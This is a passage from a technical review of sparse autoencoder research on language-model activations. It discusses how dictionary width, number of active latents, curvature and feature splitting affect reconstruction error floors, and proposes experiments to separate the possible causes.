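They used two main measures of shape. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways nearby activations vary. Curvature is how quickly the activations depart from a flat local fit, which they estimated by comparing each activation's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest. On the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation between layers in the rate of improvement at an L0 of 50, and 87% when they predicted each layer from the others. When they held out blocks of neighbouring layers, curvature and intrinsic dimension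 together explained 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any prediction from depth alone.

Most layers have SAEs at only two shared widths, which is too few to distinguish slow improvement from a high floor. Six layers, three in each model, have more. At the three in the 2B model, the fitted rate exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor in the formula and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one, so these layers differed mainly in their floors. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. Three layers per model is little evidence, and Google trained the widest Gemma Scope SAEs on too little data for their size, which could make the floors look higher than they are.

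Real layers tend to have both high curvature and high dimension, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds where the two varied independently. With 32 active latents, intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

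They propose that a few directions span a flat region, which can match a curved surface only over a short distance. This explains why curvature slows progress, but their argument that some error would remain even with unlimited width is less convincing. As latents become denser on the surface, each has to cover a smaller patch, and a smaller patch is closer to flat. Their conclusion is more cautious and leaves open whether any error would remain at infinite width.

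More active latents lowered the error at every depth of the 9B model, but error still rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle, dipped, and rose again at the end. Using the same L0 throughout the model therefore gives some layers much better reconstructions than others.

Diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, show a different pattern. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents at six layers of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with six sparsity levels at each layer. Deeper layers typically needed a higher L0 to reach a similar explained variance. In some early layers, inserting a very sparse SAE even improved the model's predictions, so a low L0 can be harmless there. All the SAEs had the same width, so the results don't show whether wider dictionaries could have made up for a low L0 in the deep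 layers.

### What the extra latents learn

A wider dictionary can reconstruct activations better by learning new features or by learning narrower versions of a smaller dictionary's features. In the second case, called feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found both new and split features in larger SAEs.

A dictionary that is too narrow also causes problems. *Feature Hedging* (2025) analyses an SAE with one latent and two features, the second of which occurs only alongside the first. As with the mixing caused by a low L0, the latent reconstructs best when it tilts from the first feature towards the second. If the first feature appears alone on 20% of inputs and both appear on 5%, the best tilt is about 13 degrees. Here, though, the remedy is to add another latent to the dictionary. In the paper's toy models, SAEs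 with as many latents as features learned the true directions.

A stronger L1 penalty did not help when features tended to exclude one another, because the mixing added no active latents for the penalty to remove. If real models have far more features than any dictionary has latents, all SAEs trained on them are narrow in this sense.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about width. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers an atom $i$ if the SAE's sparsity matches $K$, its error is close to the best possible, and

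$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the atom occurs, $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and more atoms qualify. Widening a dictionary should therefore add rare features while keeping the common ones.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$th most common atom falls as $i^{-2}$, the number of atoms certain to be recovered grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the width $m$ doubles that number. The theorem also excludes atoms that always occur together, and Peng and colleagues need a separate result for general and specific features. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

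They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was usually about 1% and never more than 15%.

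These figures show that much of a dictionary is stable, but not that its latents are pure. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. An equal blend of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so a blended latent in the small dictionary could match a pure one in a larger dictionary. Matching latents by when they fire gave similar figures, 60% for one model and 66% for the other, which makes the finding of stability more convincing.

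The theory's most surprising prediction is that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a still larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the family of atoms "pet", "dog" and "cat".

| Latents available for the family | Directions learned | Does one latent fire for every pet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly "pet", with some "dog" and "cat" | Yes |
| 2 | "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" | No |
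| 3 | "pet", "dog" and "cat" | Yes |

They found this pattern for texts beginning with the letter "a". In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on 96% of texts beginning with "ab" and 99% of texts beginning with "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% of the "ab" texts and 39% of the "as" texts, and separate latents covered "ab" and "as". With 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on 95% and 98%, alongside latents specific to "ab" and "as".

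The dictionaries also differed in how many latents were active. Those with up to 4,096 latents had 32 active, while the largest two had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents, the splitting disappeared. They conclude that it may mainly come from too low a limit on active latents. The missing general latent came back without any extra width, which is good evidence that width alone is a poor substitute for a higher $k$.

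In the pet example, an SAE with one active latent needs a combined direction to represent a dog accurately, no matter how large its dictionary is. Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings of whole texts, so splitting in the residual stream may have other causes.

A wider dictionary also fails to correct an L0 that is much too high. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained L1 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In one setting, the average input contained about six features, but an SAE with 256 latents used about 78 latents. With more active latents than dimensions, the SAE unsurprisingly reconstructed its inputs almost perfectly, but only 0.1% of the features had a closely matching latent of their own.

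Doubling the width to 512 raised this share to 3.6%. Plascencia calls width the strongest influence on recovery, which is true by this measure. But tripling the penalty at the original width improved the median cosine between a feature and its best match slightly more, from 0.57 to 0.73, compared with 0.71 after doubling the width. In 5 of the 20 runs with the wider dictionary, at least two latents learned the same feature while most features still had no close match.

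### Sparsity or the linear model?

The floor could come from the sparsity constraint. If activations are sums of $K$ features and the SAE can use only $k$ of them, some error remains when $k$ is too small. Alternatively, activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case part of the error would remain even at the right L0.

Raising $k$ in a very wide dictionary would help to distinguish these explanations. It would show that sparsity causes the floor if the floor nearly vanished while $k$ was still far below the number of dimensions, and the newly active latents stood for separate concepts that reappeared in independently trained dictionaries. If a substantial floor remained with $k$ well above any plausible number of active features, the floor would come from the linear model's failure to fit the activations.

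A drop in the error floor would not by itself show that the extra active latents are finding sparse features, because extra active latents reduce the error on any data, including noise. As a control, the experiment also needs SAEs trained on random vectors whose variance in each direction matches that of the real activations. If the floor fell no faster on the real activations than on the control, the extra latents would probably not be finding sparse features.

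Curvature makes the result harder to interpret. On a surface with $D$ dimensions, Zaher and colleagues' argument for a floor applies only while

$$k < D + \frac{D(D+1)}{2}$$

because more active latents could also span the directions in which the surface bends. They estimate $D$ at about 15 to 26 for the six layers with the most SAEs, which puts the limit between 135 and 377. A floor that disappeared in this range might therefore come from curvature. To check, researchers could look at whether the added latents make sense individually or only jointly describe a position on a surface. The second result would count against a model with one direction per concept, even though a higher $k$ had removed the error.

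Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that increasing the number of active latents, $k$, is unlikely to remove the floor by itself. Quadrupling $k$ lowers the floor by only 11%, and halving the floor would take about 3,500 times as many active latents, far beyond the range where the formula applies. The decline in nonlinear error at higher L0 is more encouraging, but Engels and colleagues had no noise control, so the decline could partly reflect extra active latents improving reconstruction on any data.
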